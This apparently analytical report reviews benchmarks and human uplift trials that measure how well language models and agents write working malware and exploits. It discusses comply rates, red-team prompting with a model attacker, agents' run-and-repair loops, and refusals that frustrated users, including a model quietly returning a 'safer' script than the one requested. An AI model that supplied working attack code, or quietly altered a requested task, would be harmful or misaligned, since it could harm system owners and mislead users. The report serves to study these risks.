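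Guo and colleagues also let models revise their code after seeing the judge's score and comments. DeepSeekCoder's score rose from 49.4 to 79.4 per cent, while the share of its programs that the scanners flagged stayed at 4.4 per cent. Some of the rise came from the model refusing less often. The revisions may also have improved the score more than the code, but the scanners are too crude to confirm this.

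Young and Moody describe a newer scale from MalwareBench (2025), which has four levels from irrelevant to fully realised malicious code. Three people labelled 300 answers, and GPT-4o agreed with their labels about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to about 90 per cent when the researchers merged the two lower levels into one and the two upper levels into another. Model judges thus seem fairly good at separating useful answers from useless ones, but weaker at finer distinctions, such as whether a program is finished or nearly finished.

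### Code that parses and code that runs

Software can check whether code parses, so this test requires no human judgment. *MalGEN* (2025) cites an early measurement from 2024, in which Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write 400 malware variants. Of these, 211 (53 per cent) compiled. Compiling rules out syntax errors and some missing parts, but the program can still crash or do the wrong thing.

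*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) tested coding agents built on seven models, using four checks in a fixed order. A judge model decided whether the agent had complied and whether the resulting program could do harm, which excluded programs that were only educational templates. If the program could do harm, software checked whether it parsed, and a separate agent, which could not edit the files, tried to build and run it in a sandbox.

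The table shows the results for agents that started with an empty folder, as percentages of all requests. It lists six of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Complied | Harmful | Parsed | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 78 | 75 | 42 |
| Mistral Large | 77 | 74 | 69 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 70 | 61 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 | 49 | 46 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 19 |
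| o1 | 24 | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Average of all seven | 61 | 58 | 52 | 27 |

On average, nine in ten of the harmful programs parsed, but fewer than half ran. The choice of measure also changes which model looks most dangerous. Llama complied with many more requests than Qwen3, but Qwen3 produced more harmful programs that ran.

Saha and colleagues compared the run-time verdicts on 50 examples with their own and found no mistakes. But "ran" means only that the program reached its end and reported no error. The ex-employee's program would pass even though it copies nothing. The check can also be too strict, since a program that needs a particular network may fail in a sandbox but work on that network. The check is still clearly better than judging compliance alone, and Young and Moody found no other collection among their 13 that used all four checks.

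### Code that achieves its effect

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored syntax and function separately in *PentestEval*. They built 12 vulnerable test systems and tested nine models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to Claude 3.7, on individual stages of penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In one stage, the model received a description of a weakness and the intended result, and had to write an exploit, which is code or a command that takes advantage of the weakness.

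On average, 69 per cent of the exploits ran without a syntax error, but only 26 per cent had the intended effect. These averages deserve some caution, because two models scored higher for function than for syntax on command-line exploits, which should be impossible under the paper's definitions. The figures for Python scripts don't have this problem, and the gap is wider, with 74 per cent for syntax and 20 per cent for function. By these figures, about a quarter of the Python scripts that passed the syntax check worked.

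The most common fault, found in nearly half of the failed samples, was missing parameters, the settings an exploit needs to work. One exploit needed twelve parameters and GPT-4o supplied four. In about a third of the failures, the model had dropped or altered necessary special characters, apparently because it treated them as mistakes. Other exploits relied on files or scripts that did not exist, or misused an existing tool. A reader could learn the general approach from many of these failures, but someone who didn't already know the weakness would have trouble noticing what was missing, especially where the model had made the code look tidier.

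Yang and colleagues then tested whether models could revise 36 exploits that had syntax errors. They gave the models the error messages and up to five tries. The models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time (the paper gives averages of both 0.60 and 0.62). Yang and colleagues call this a strong ability to revise exploits, but they scored the revisions only on syntax, so a revised exploit that ran and did nothing would have counted as a success. If revised exploits worked as often as the Python scripts that were valid from the start, only about one in six of the 36 would have worked.

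*MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for AI agents, used a stricter test. The researchers wrote a separate check for each of 13 malicious behaviours and accepted a program only if the check detected that behaviour in a controlled environment. This is the best evidence that code works, but someone has to define success in advance. Guo and colleagues used a judge partly because such checks are hard to write for something as open-ended as malware. A program with a good plan but one broken step also fails this kind of test, so the test can't show whether faulty code is useful.

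### Netskope's reliability scores

In November 2025, the security company Netskope used an effect test for *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*. Malware often checks whether it is on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to study malware safely. Netskope asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo for Python scripts that make this check, then ran the scripts in three environments. A script passed if it did not crash and gave the right answer. The last column below adds a comparison with an imaginary script that always answers "no".

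| Environment | Right answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware Workstation, a common virtual machine | Yes | 10/20 | 12/20 | 0/20 |
| AWS Workspace, a virtual desktop in the cloud | Yes | 3/20 | 2/20 | 0/20 |
| Physical computer | No | 18/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |

The models scored best on the physical computer, but a script that always answered "no" would have scored even higher there. Netskope fairly describes the 18 out of 20 as a low rate of false alarms, but that score doesn't show that the scripts could detect anything. The two virtual environments are a better test of detection. If Netskope ran the same 20 scripts everywhere, at most three of GPT-4's could have passed in all three environments. The gap between the scores in the two virtual environments is an example of an environment fault.

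Netskope concluded that code from these models was too unreliable for real operations. Its researchers wanted to know whether malware could generate its own code on a victim's computer, where no one could repair it, so a script that failed was useless. An attacker who could read and edit the script first might still find it useful, but Netskope did not test this.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were already old when Netskope published these results. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 scored 18 out of 20 in the cloud environment, where GPT-4 had scored 3. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a script that always answered "yes" would have scored 20 there. Testing on the physical computer would have revealed such scripts, but Netskope gave no GPT-5 score for it. GPT-5 also answered a different request with a "safer" script that did not do what Netskope had asked, so not all of its failures were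 due to a lack of ability.

### Counting the errors that remain

*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, May 2025) tested whether models could write working exploits for five exercises from SEED Labs, a collection of teaching material on software security. Each exercise contains a program with a known weakness. When the models' code failed, the researchers measured how far it was from working. Script kiddies are unskilled attackers who rely on tools made by others. Jin and Li work at UNSW Sydney, and Fu works at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.

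Each exercise had two forms. The original form only removed comments that would have guided the reader. The other form replaced the names of variables and functions with numbered labels. Renaming does not change how a program behaves, so an exploit for one form should work in much the same way on the other. But renaming makes the exercise harder to recognise for a model that saw it in training.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and three small open models: Llama 3, Dolphin-Mistral and Dolphin-Phi. The largest of these three had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-4o also played the attacker, reading each answer and asking for improvements for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared each model's final code with their own solution to the exercise and counted the errors that stopped the code from working.

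Most of the models cooperated. GPT-4o did so in 97 per cent of its responses and Llama 3 in 27 per cent. Some models produced working exploits for two of the five original exercises, but no model produced any for the renamed ones. GPT-4o usually made only one or two errors per attempt.

Dolphin-Mistral did best on the original exercises but made many more mistakes on the renamed ones, so Jin and colleagues suspected that it had seen the teaching material in training. If the benchmark had included only the original exercises, researchers could have mistaken memorization for skill. But the names in a program also give clues about what it does, and losing those clues may explain some of the drop after renaming.

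Each model attempted each exercise twice, for a total of ten attempts per exercise. Jin and colleagues listed the recurring errors. This report gives only the kind of each error and identifies the exercises by letter.

| Exercise | Kind of error | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | A component of the wrong length | 60% |
| A | Components in the wrong order | 30% |
| B | A wrongly calculated size | 100% |
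| B | Necessary values wrong or missing | 50% |
| C | Output without the intended effect, often far too elaborate | 90% |
| D | No allowance for the part that chance plays | 60% |
| D | No preparation for a further try | 60% |
| E | No allowance for the part that chance plays | 60% |
| E | A standard safeguard that defeats the attack | 60% |

### Whether one error means nearly there

The errors in exercise B suggest that a low error count can make an exploit seem closer to finished than it is. Jin and colleagues saw GPT-4o's low count as a sign of considerable potential, but all ten attempts at the exercise had the same size wrong, whichever model wrote them and whichever form of the exercise it saw. Up to 15 rounds of requests for improvement did not help. A careless slip would probably have appeared in only some of the attempts.

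Jin and colleagues suggest that the models may have made this error either because they were bad at arithmetic or because they didn't connect the size with what determines it. Someone who knows which calculation to do could correct bad arithmetic in a minute. In the second case, the user would have to work out what determines the size, and the draft would be little help because it gives only a wrong number.

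From all five exercises, Jin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned what an attack looks like but not how it works. The safeguard in exercise E fits this idea. It is good practice in ordinary programs, and the models may have added it by default, even though it made the attack impossible. In exercise B, some attempts had the right overall shape but junk in place of the important values. The researchers call their explanation speculation and did not test it rigorously. Most of their models were also small, so a common error may reflect the limits of their size.

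If they are right, these drafts had plenty of conceptual content but didn't explain why the attack works, which is what a beginner most needs. Without that explanation, a beginner can't tell which part of a draft is wrong.

The number of errors also doesn't measure how hard each one is to fix. In an invented example, one draft has five simple faults and a novice has a 90 per cent chance of repairing each, so the chance of repairing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Another draft has a single fault that the novice has only a 5 per cent chance of repairing. The second draft is much further from working for that person, despite having fewer errors. Edit similarity, the character-based score that Dibia and colleagues tried, has much the same weakness, and both measures need a correct solution for comparison.

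An error that always recurs may be convenient for an expert. Someone who has found the wrong size in exercise B once will know where to look in every later draft.

### Results from newer models

The error counts were already becoming outdated when they were published. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared during the research, and Jin and colleagues expected them to do better. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in Netskope's cloud test is consistent with that expectation.

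By October 2026, even very small models could pass some tests of whether their code worked. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven open models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all smaller than any model in the SEED Labs study. They graded the models' code by running it in a sandbox. One task was to list the contents of folders, which ordinary programs routinely do, and the other was to write a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer.

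With the best set-up, the largest model succeeded within five tries every time on both tasks in Python. In Lua, a less widely used programming language, its success rates were 100 per cent for listing folders and 99.2 per cent for the backdoor. Such results make it hard to argue from the failures of 2025 that models in general cannot write working malicious code. The two tasks are narrow, though, so the results are weak evidence about a whole attack.

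"Within five tries" is also an easier standard than it sounds. The measure, called pass@5, is the chance that at least one of five answers works. If the tries were independent and each had a chance p of working, then

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

A p of 62 per cent would give a pass@5 of about 99.2 per cent, even though nearly two in five individual answers would be faulty. The sandbox tests identify a working answer automatically, but a person without such tests has to find one among the five. In the IBM experiment, programmers did no better with five drafts than with one.

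Success also depended more on how the researchers formulated the task than on the prompting technique. The best results came from giving the model a detailed description of the method and some examples. An expert can supply these, but a beginner who knows only the desired result may not be able to, and would probably get worse code from the same model.

### Grades without a user

No person tries to use the output in any of these tests. Even the attacker in the SEED Labs study was a model. The grades therefore describe the code but do not measure how much it would help a person do harm.

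Code that fails a test can still be useful. Netskope counted both a script that crashed because of a small mistake and a script built on a wrong idea as failures, but a skilled programmer might fix the first in two minutes and have to throw away the second. A novice, meanwhile, may be unable to use code that passed. The sandbox comes with the right software installed and the target in place, and the researchers decide when to run the program and know what should happen. A novice may have to manage all of this alone, on a computer they have never seen.

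The people who design these tests also do some of the attacker's work. In PentestEval, experts had already chosen the weakness and given the model the information it needed at each stage, so the scores probably overstate what a beginner working alone could achieve. On the other hand, CyberSecEval allowed only one request per answer, whereas a real user can report an error and ask for a correction. Scoring agents step by step captures some of this exchange, but still doesn't involve a human user.

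PentestEval comes closest to having a baseline. Yang and colleagues compared the models with an automatic search of Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. The search found a working exploit in 5.6 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 26 per cent for the models. That difference of about 20 percentage points is not uplift in the sense used here, because a person with internet search could look beyond one collection or adapt an exploit that almost fitted, and so might do much better than the automatic search.

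## Trials with people attempting hacking tasks

Researchers measure uplift directly by running trials in which volunteers attempt legal hacking exercises with and without a model. Most of the trials have been small, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The trials suggest that the chatbots of 2025 helped novices more with beginning an attack than with completing one.

### Early trials with older models

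In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) described a week-long experiment they ran in June 2023 for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Three of the four participants had never written code, and the fourth had three years' experience. They worked through two sets of online exercises, one about finding files and passwords on a remote computer and the other about extracting hidden information from a website. At each level they used either Google or ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Four people are too few to compare speeds usefully, but the experiment is informative about what novices do with wrong answers.

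ChatGPT was most useful when a participant needed a single command, such as one that searches a set of files for a word. Participants found asking ChatGPT much faster than looking online, and several liked being able to ask what a command did. ChatGPT helped less with open-ended levels, where participants had to work out what to ask for. It also refused more often as the exercises began to resemble hacking.

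In one of the hardest levels, participants had to recover a value from its scrambled form and the code that had scrambled it. ChatGPT often wrote code that undid the steps in the wrong order. ChatGPT could not run code at the time, but it sometimes made up an answer when participants asked what a piece of code would output. Some participants came to believe that it could run code.

In one of these answers, 25 of the 30 characters were in the right place, including those at the beginning and the end, so a quick look would not reveal the mistake. The answer would score at least 0.83 out of 1 on edit similarity, but it was useless for the next step. One participant followed a wrong value for more than an hour and called the experience a "tailspin". The participant also called ChatGPT's ease of use "kind of a false comfort". Google was slower and its results contradicted each other, but the participant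 had at least learned from that not to trust them.

Mistakes like this are the hardest to repair, because the person doesn't know they are there. Hamin and Scott concluded that ChatGPT was not ready to guide novices through an unfamiliar system, although it could help with tasks that vary little. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a novice will still find it hard to check an answer that is almost right.

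*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger trial with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts, who had hacked professionally, taken part in realistic hacking exercises or earned a hacking qualification. The other half counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and so knew more about computers than most people.

Each participant spent an hour attacking one practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with a search engine and a version of Meta's Llama 3 405B without safety filters. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: finding out what the target was running, finding a weakness, using it to run commands, and gaining full control.

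| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model | 39, compared with 32 without it | 6% fewer than without it |
| Average time saved on a phase completed in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference between the hours | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Felt that they learned faster with the model | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |

The p-value of 0.34 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time if the two hours did not differ. The gain was also small in absolute terms. Novices completed an average of 1.03 of the four phases without the model and 1.26 with it, and none completed all four in either hour.

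The order of the hours makes even this gain hard to interpret. The researchers swapped the two machines at random, so a difference in difficulty between them should even out. But the hour with the model always came second, and the difference between the hours therefore combines three things:

difference = effect of the model + effect of an hour's practice − effect of tiredness and time pressure

Practice alone could account for the novices' seven extra phases. The model may instead have helped more than the results show, because some sessions overran and participants may have hurried through the second hour. One participant was slower because they waited for the model to finish its answers so that the observers would have the complete text. Wan and colleagues listed these problems and drew no firm conclusion. If half the participants had started with the model, the effects of practice and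 tiredness would have largely cancelled out.

One expert commented that the model was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. That expert found its answers conceptually useful even when they did not lead to a working attack. But participants' opinions of how much the model had helped them reach their goals had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much time they had saved. METR's developers similarly misjudged the effect of AI on their work.

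### RAND's trial for the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a much larger trial from RAND. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours, which is much more realistic than the one hour Meta allowed.

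The people without AI were a separate group, so nobody's results were affected by having first worked under the other condition. The exercises covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses. Aguirre and colleagues arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to end.

Access to AI generally did not produce a statistically significant increase in how many participants completed whole chains, at any skill level. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

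An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, but a trial of this size cannot measure it precisely. In an invented example with 40 novices in each group, where 50 per cent finished with AI and 32 per cent without it, the 95 per cent interval for the gain would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. The 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants would be even less certain. If the technical groups were the same size and had similar completion rates, the margin of error on that gap would be about 30 points either way. The result is some evidence that AI helps novices more, but it doesn't establish this.

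Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because these figures exclude everyone who failed, the people being compared may differ in skill. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they probably took longer than the strong novices who could finish alone, so the novice figure would understate how much AI helped.

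Refusals slowed some participants. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of these people, or about one in five of all participants with AI access, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards in place, whereas Meta had tested a model without them.

### Help with starting an attack

The gain for novices was largest on the first questions of each chain, a pattern Aguirre and colleagues call onboarding uplift. They contrast it with execution uplift, which continues through every stage of an attack.

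An invented example shows how the two kinds of uplift would look in a trial. An attack has three steps, and a person without a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step they reach. One model raises the chance on the first step to 80 per cent but gives no help after that. Another raises the chance on every step to 60 per cent.

| Share of people who complete | No model | Help with the first step only | A little help with every step |
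|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Step 2 | 25% | 40% | 36% |
| Step 3, the whole attack | 12.5% | 20% | 21.6% |

Uplift shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to 7.5 when people get help on the first step only, but stays near 10 points when they get a little help throughout. RAND's results for novices look more like the first pattern.

The example also shows that helping people start an attack can lead to more completed attacks. The share of people who finish rises from 12.5 to 20 per cent, even though the model gives no help with the later steps. This happens only if people have some chance of completing those steps alone. On RAND's harder chains they had almost no chance, so more people starting well did not lead to more people finishing.

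The closest evidence in the published trials that conceptual help has value without a completed attack is onboarding uplift, the help a model gives novices who don't know where to begin. They can learn from it which tool to open and what to look for. Faulty code could give them the same information, even if it crashes.

Several other explanations fit the same pattern. A model may have been able to answer the early questions with a single working command, as ChatGPT did on the easy levels of the Atlantic Council exercises. If so, novices gained from correct code rather than from ideas. The later questions may have been too hard for any amount of help from a 2025 chatbot to make a visible difference. Models may also have refused more often at the later stages, where requests look more clearly like attacks.

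The results on later questions may also understate AI's usefulness. If AI helped weaker novices get past the early questions, the group with AI would have included more weak people at the later ones, and their failures would lower its results there. Chance may also explain some of the difference between early and late questions, because the novices' gains were uncertain even on a whole chain.

RAND's researchers suspect that motivation is part of onboarding uplift, but it is hard to separate from knowledge. A person who answers the first question quickly may feel able to continue, regardless of what they learned from the answer. A trial could separate the two by giving some people encouragement and an easy first task, and giving others the names of the right tools, but RAND's trial was not designed to do this.

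### Code for script kiddies

RAND's participants received whatever a chatbot gave them, including explanations, commands and refusals. A narrower trial, *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), tested the effect of model-written code. It used eight hacking tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically try, and experts checked that the steps of each were feasible. The researchers then compared 38 novices' progress with model-written code and with only the internet, over 101 attempts.

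With code, participants completed an average of 0.88 more steps (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71). The interval excludes zero, making this the only one of these trials with a statistically significant overall gain for novices, but it is wide, ranging from almost no benefit to nearly two extra steps. The measure counts progress rather than completed attacks, so, like the RAND results, the gain may partly reflect people getting further before they failed.

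The results were less clear when analysed by task. The code group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If code made no difference and each task were an independent coin toss, the code group would do at least this well about 3.5 per cent of the time. But some people attempted several tasks, so the tasks were not fully independent.

Che and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen person with code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. They found 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72, which is not significantly different from 0.5. Each task had only about 13 attempts across the two groups, so this analysis could have missed a real effect.

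Among participants who worked in both settings, the weaker ones gained the most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between themselves and the top performers. RAND's trial also found a larger gain for novices, but some of the improvement here could be regression to the mean. A person who did badly on one task partly through bad luck will tend to do better on another, with or without code.

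The trial compares having code with having no code, so it does not show that a faulty draft produces a gain of 0.88 steps. The entire gain could have come from the parts of the code that worked. In a separate part of the research, Che and colleagues tested ten models and found that most wrote functionally complete code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote the code that was closest to ready for use. The novices may therefore have had code that mostly worked. The published summary does not give the number of faults in the code they received or the number of repairs they made.

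### Failing code in a live competition

A study by William & Mary, an American university, and IBM recorded more of what happens when a model's answers fail. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition. Most were undergraduates. By their own ratings, twelve had no expertise in the subjects the competition covered and ten were novices.

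The competition had 17 new challenges, so neither people nor models could look up the answers. Participants had an assistant with three of Anthropic's Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 people and surveyed participants before and after the competition. There was no comparison group without AI, so the study cannot measure how much AI helped them. Its strength is its record of what people did after the assistant gave a bad answer.

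Participants said they lost time to flawed reasoning, hallucinations, non-working code and refusals. Afterwards, they trusted the models less and expected less of them. Trust fell most among people who knew more about hacking, probably because they were better able to recognise a bad answer. Only 44 per cent still planned to use AI for security work.

One of the researchers labelled the mistakes in the chats. The main kinds were as follows.

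| What went wrong | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 214 |
| Made-up information | 182 |
| Overconfidence or flattery | 66 |
| A tool that failed or could not do the task | 63 |
| Mathematical mistakes | 43 |
| Faulty text or code, such as code that did not meet the request | 33 |
| Refusals | 19 |

Faults in the code itself were much rarer than faulty reasoning, though a single answer could count under more than one heading, and another reader might have labelled some answers differently. Some of the non-working code that participants complained about may have correctly implemented a wrong idea, in which case better code would not have helped them.

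Refusals were the least common problem in the table, but several people called them the most frustrating part of using AI. People with little experience of AI received 91 per cent of the refusals.

The study also recorded 30 near misses, in which the model gave nearly correct answers or instructions, alongside 230 clear failures and 212 clear successes. The small share of near misses counts against the idea that failed help is usually one small repair away from success, at least in this competition. Only nine of the near-miss chats showed whether the user had noticed the error. Five users had and four had not, which is a tiny sample but fits the Atlantic Council's experience with the 30-character answer.

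### Trust, persistence and repeated prompts

Falling trust did not make people careful. Before the competition, most participants said they preferred to understand a model's code or commands before running them. But during it, the median time between the model suggesting something and the user pasting back the result was 23 seconds. Users rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggested commands after reading them. Even very experienced users behaved this way.

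In the IBM translation experiment, by contrast, many programmers never ran their code. Running code immediately reveals crashes quickly, so they waste almost no time, but it does little to expose a mistaken plan. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the chats and found that people with little hacking knowledge got stuck in "rabbit holes", making one change after another to an approach that could never work. As they ran out of ideas, their questions became vaguer, and so did the model's answers.

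Another common response to failure was what Tang and colleagues call answer shopping. A participant pasted in the whole challenge, got a wrong answer, and pasted it in again without adding any information. This happened after 23 per cent of requests to solve a whole challenge and was most common in the weakest teams. The researchers compare it to playing a slot machine, because each attempt takes little effort and might work.

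Answer shopping had a reported success rate of 13 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for novices overall. However, an appendix defines the 13 per cent as the share of these attempts that failed, so the figure is uncertain. Even if 13 per cent is the success rate, repeating requests may not be what lowered it. People mostly repeat a request after it has failed, so they do it more on hard challenges, where any method would succeed less often.

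Still, the chats show why patience alone may not fix a bad draft. When people repeat a request in the same chat without adding information, the model's new answer depends partly on its earlier ones, so it may well repeat the same mistake. These participants spent time on failing code without getting much closer to a solution.

Over time, the weaker teams also handed the model larger tasks. Someone who had asked early on for a particular command might later ask only what to try next. The stronger teams instead gave the model whole challenges at the start, when easy points were available, then divided the harder ones into smaller tasks and did more of the thinking themselves.

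Some beginners did much better. One participant with no experience in any of the competition's subjects kept asking the assistant for information and used what they learned in later requests. They solved several challenges and finished with the second-highest score among those with no experience. They believed they could not have solved the challenges without AI, and said their greatest difficulty was not knowing what to ask. A participant in the Atlantic Council experiment had described the same difficulty.

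Experience with AI appears to have mattered a great deal. Among people who knew little about hacking but had used AI for security challenges before, 64 per cent reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with little experience of either, 85 per cent solved at most one challenge. People with more AI experience succeeded at 62 per cent of their tasks, compared with 27 per cent for the others, although all of them had the same models. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, however, so those who had used AI for security challenges may also have been more motivated or better at solving problems in general.

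A novice at hacking may be skilled at using AI, which matters when judging who benefits from a faulty draft. A person who can't repair code may still know how to get a model to do it, by describing what happened and supplying the error message. For that person, the repair cost C in the earlier formula depends on skill with the model as well as with code.

### The same models without the people

Tang and colleagues also gave the 17 challenges to four agents, each running on the same three Claude models that the participants had used. The best agent solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 4,600 points.

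Some of the trouble that participants complained about with non-working code must have come from what they told the model and what they did with its answers. If the models had been unable to write working solutions, the agents would have failed too. A draft that is useless to a novice may work once the model gets the error message and another try, which an agent provides automatically.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the people. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the best ones could install tools and run commands directly. For Claude Code, the researchers reported the best result from six versions of the instructions. The choice of agent also made a large difference. With Sonnet 4.5, the best agent solved 12 challenges but the weakest solved only 3, because its developers had given it a more limited way of using tools. With Haiku 3.5, no agent solved more than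 3.

Agents sometimes failed in the same way as novices. Claude Code misunderstood one coding challenge and kept writing the same solution in different words until it ran out of time. People were useful because they could recognise a dead end. The developers of the best agent later gave it occasional help with the five challenges it had failed. In one case, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a computer without one. A person told it to examine the program without running it, supplied a missing file and suggested looking at more of the code.

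With this kind of help, the agent solved two more challenges and reached 5,700 points, more than any human team. The people helping were experts, so this result is weak evidence of what a novice could add. But they helped mostly by changing the plan, which is also the part of a faulty draft that novices in the competition found hardest to judge.

### No trial has compared faulty with working code

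No published trial has randomly given people either faulty or working code for a hacking task and compared how far they got. An unpublished one may exist. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers do not always publish the results of uplift studies and often omit details of their methods for safety reasons.

The closest published design to a trial of faulty malicious code comes from ordinary programming. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), participants solved Python tasks with a version of ChatGPT that researchers had altered to insert security weaknesses. The researchers examined the code participants submitted rather than the code ChatGPT first showed them, because a person may remove a fault along the way. A trial of faulty malicious code would need to do the same. But a program with a security weakness can still do everything its user wanted, so the user may never see an error. The experiment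 therefore tests whether people notice a hidden danger, not whether they can use code that fails.

Without a trial that controls the faults, an overall result cannot reveal what faulty code contributes. Suppose that a share w of people get working code and the rest get faulty code. Then

overall uplift = w × uplift from working code + (1 − w) × uplift from faulty code

A trial that records only overall uplift can't separate the effect of faulty code from that of working code. If half the participants get working code, half get faulty code, and overall uplift is 10 points, working code might have added 20 points and faulty code nothing. But working code might also have added 30 points while faulty code took away 10, or both might have added 10. The effects are even harder to separate in real conversations, because one person may get working code, faulty code, a refusal and a good explanation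 within an hour.

A trial that could settle whether faulty code helps attackers would need at least four groups: one with only the internet, one with a faulty draft, one with a working version of the same draft, and one with a description of the approach but no code. Comparing the faulty draft with the internet would show how much the draft helped, and comparing it with the working version would show how much the fault reduced that help. The description group would be the most important for testing whether the help comes from the ideas, because if people did as well with a description as with a faulty draft, the code would be adding nothing.

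The researchers would also have to vary the kind of fault. They would need to record when people noticed a fault, how long they spent on it and when they gave up.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 30 per cent, such a trial would need about 290 people in each of the two groups being compared. A trial with four groups of that size would need about 1,160 people, more than seven times as many as RAND recruited. Counting completed steps might reduce that number but would measure harm less directly.

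A trial would also have to be quick, because models change before trials finish. RAND's participants completed their last sessions in January 2026. Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code, using models available by April, could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour.

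## Tests of agents that run and correct their own code

Novices in the hacking trials often got stuck because they could not tell what was wrong with a model's answer. An agent does much of the debugging itself by running its code, reading the error, changing the code and running it again. If faulty drafts protect potential victims mainly because unskilled people can't repair them, agents could remove most of that protection.

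### The run-and-repair loop

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a test made of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, describe the loop as a series of turns. In each turn, the agent reads its memory and writes a response containing a command. The test system executes the command and returns the output, such as an error message. The agent then adds both to its memory. In symbols,

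rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

where t is the number of the turn, m is the agent's memory, r is its response, a is the command in that response, s is the state of the computer and o is the output. The memory of the 2024 agent held only its instructions and its last three responses and outputs, so it could easily repeat a mistake from four turns earlier.

Suppose an agent writes the backup script from the earlier examples, and the script crashes because the destination folder does not exist. The error message names the folder, so the agent creates it and runs the script again. This time the script ends without an error but copies nothing. The agent will continue correcting the script only if it checks the second disk and finds it empty.

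Capture-the-flag challenges always test whether the code had its intended effect, because the agent either recovers the hidden text or doesn't. Some real attacks also allow this test, since an attacker can see whether stolen files have arrived.

### Many attempts at a low success rate

The formula for pass@5 works for any number of attempts. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

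1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5 per cent, an agent that makes 50 attempts succeeds at least once 92 per cent of the time. But the 5 per cent could be an average over tasks the agent can do fairly easily and tasks it can't do at all. The last column below assumes that the agent has a 10 per cent chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the other half.

| Attempts | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none |
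|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Real attempts are not independent, partly because the agent learns from them. An error message can make the next attempt much more likely to succeed. A misunderstanding makes later attempts less likely to succeed. In the competition studied by William & Mary and IBM, for example, Claude Code kept rewriting one wrong solution until its time ran out.

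Predictions that rely on the independence assumption can be far off, as a 2025 hacking contest for technology companies shows. According to Anthropic, Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more over the next two days. If each remaining challenge had kept the same 43 per cent chance of being solved every hour, only about one would have been left after five more hours. The model is old now, but the same error would occur with any agent that finds some tasks easy and others impossible.

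Separate runs are closer to independent than turns within one run, because each run starts with an empty memory. Pass@k, the general form of pass@5, measures success over k such runs. It is the main statistic the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports when it tests models before release, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

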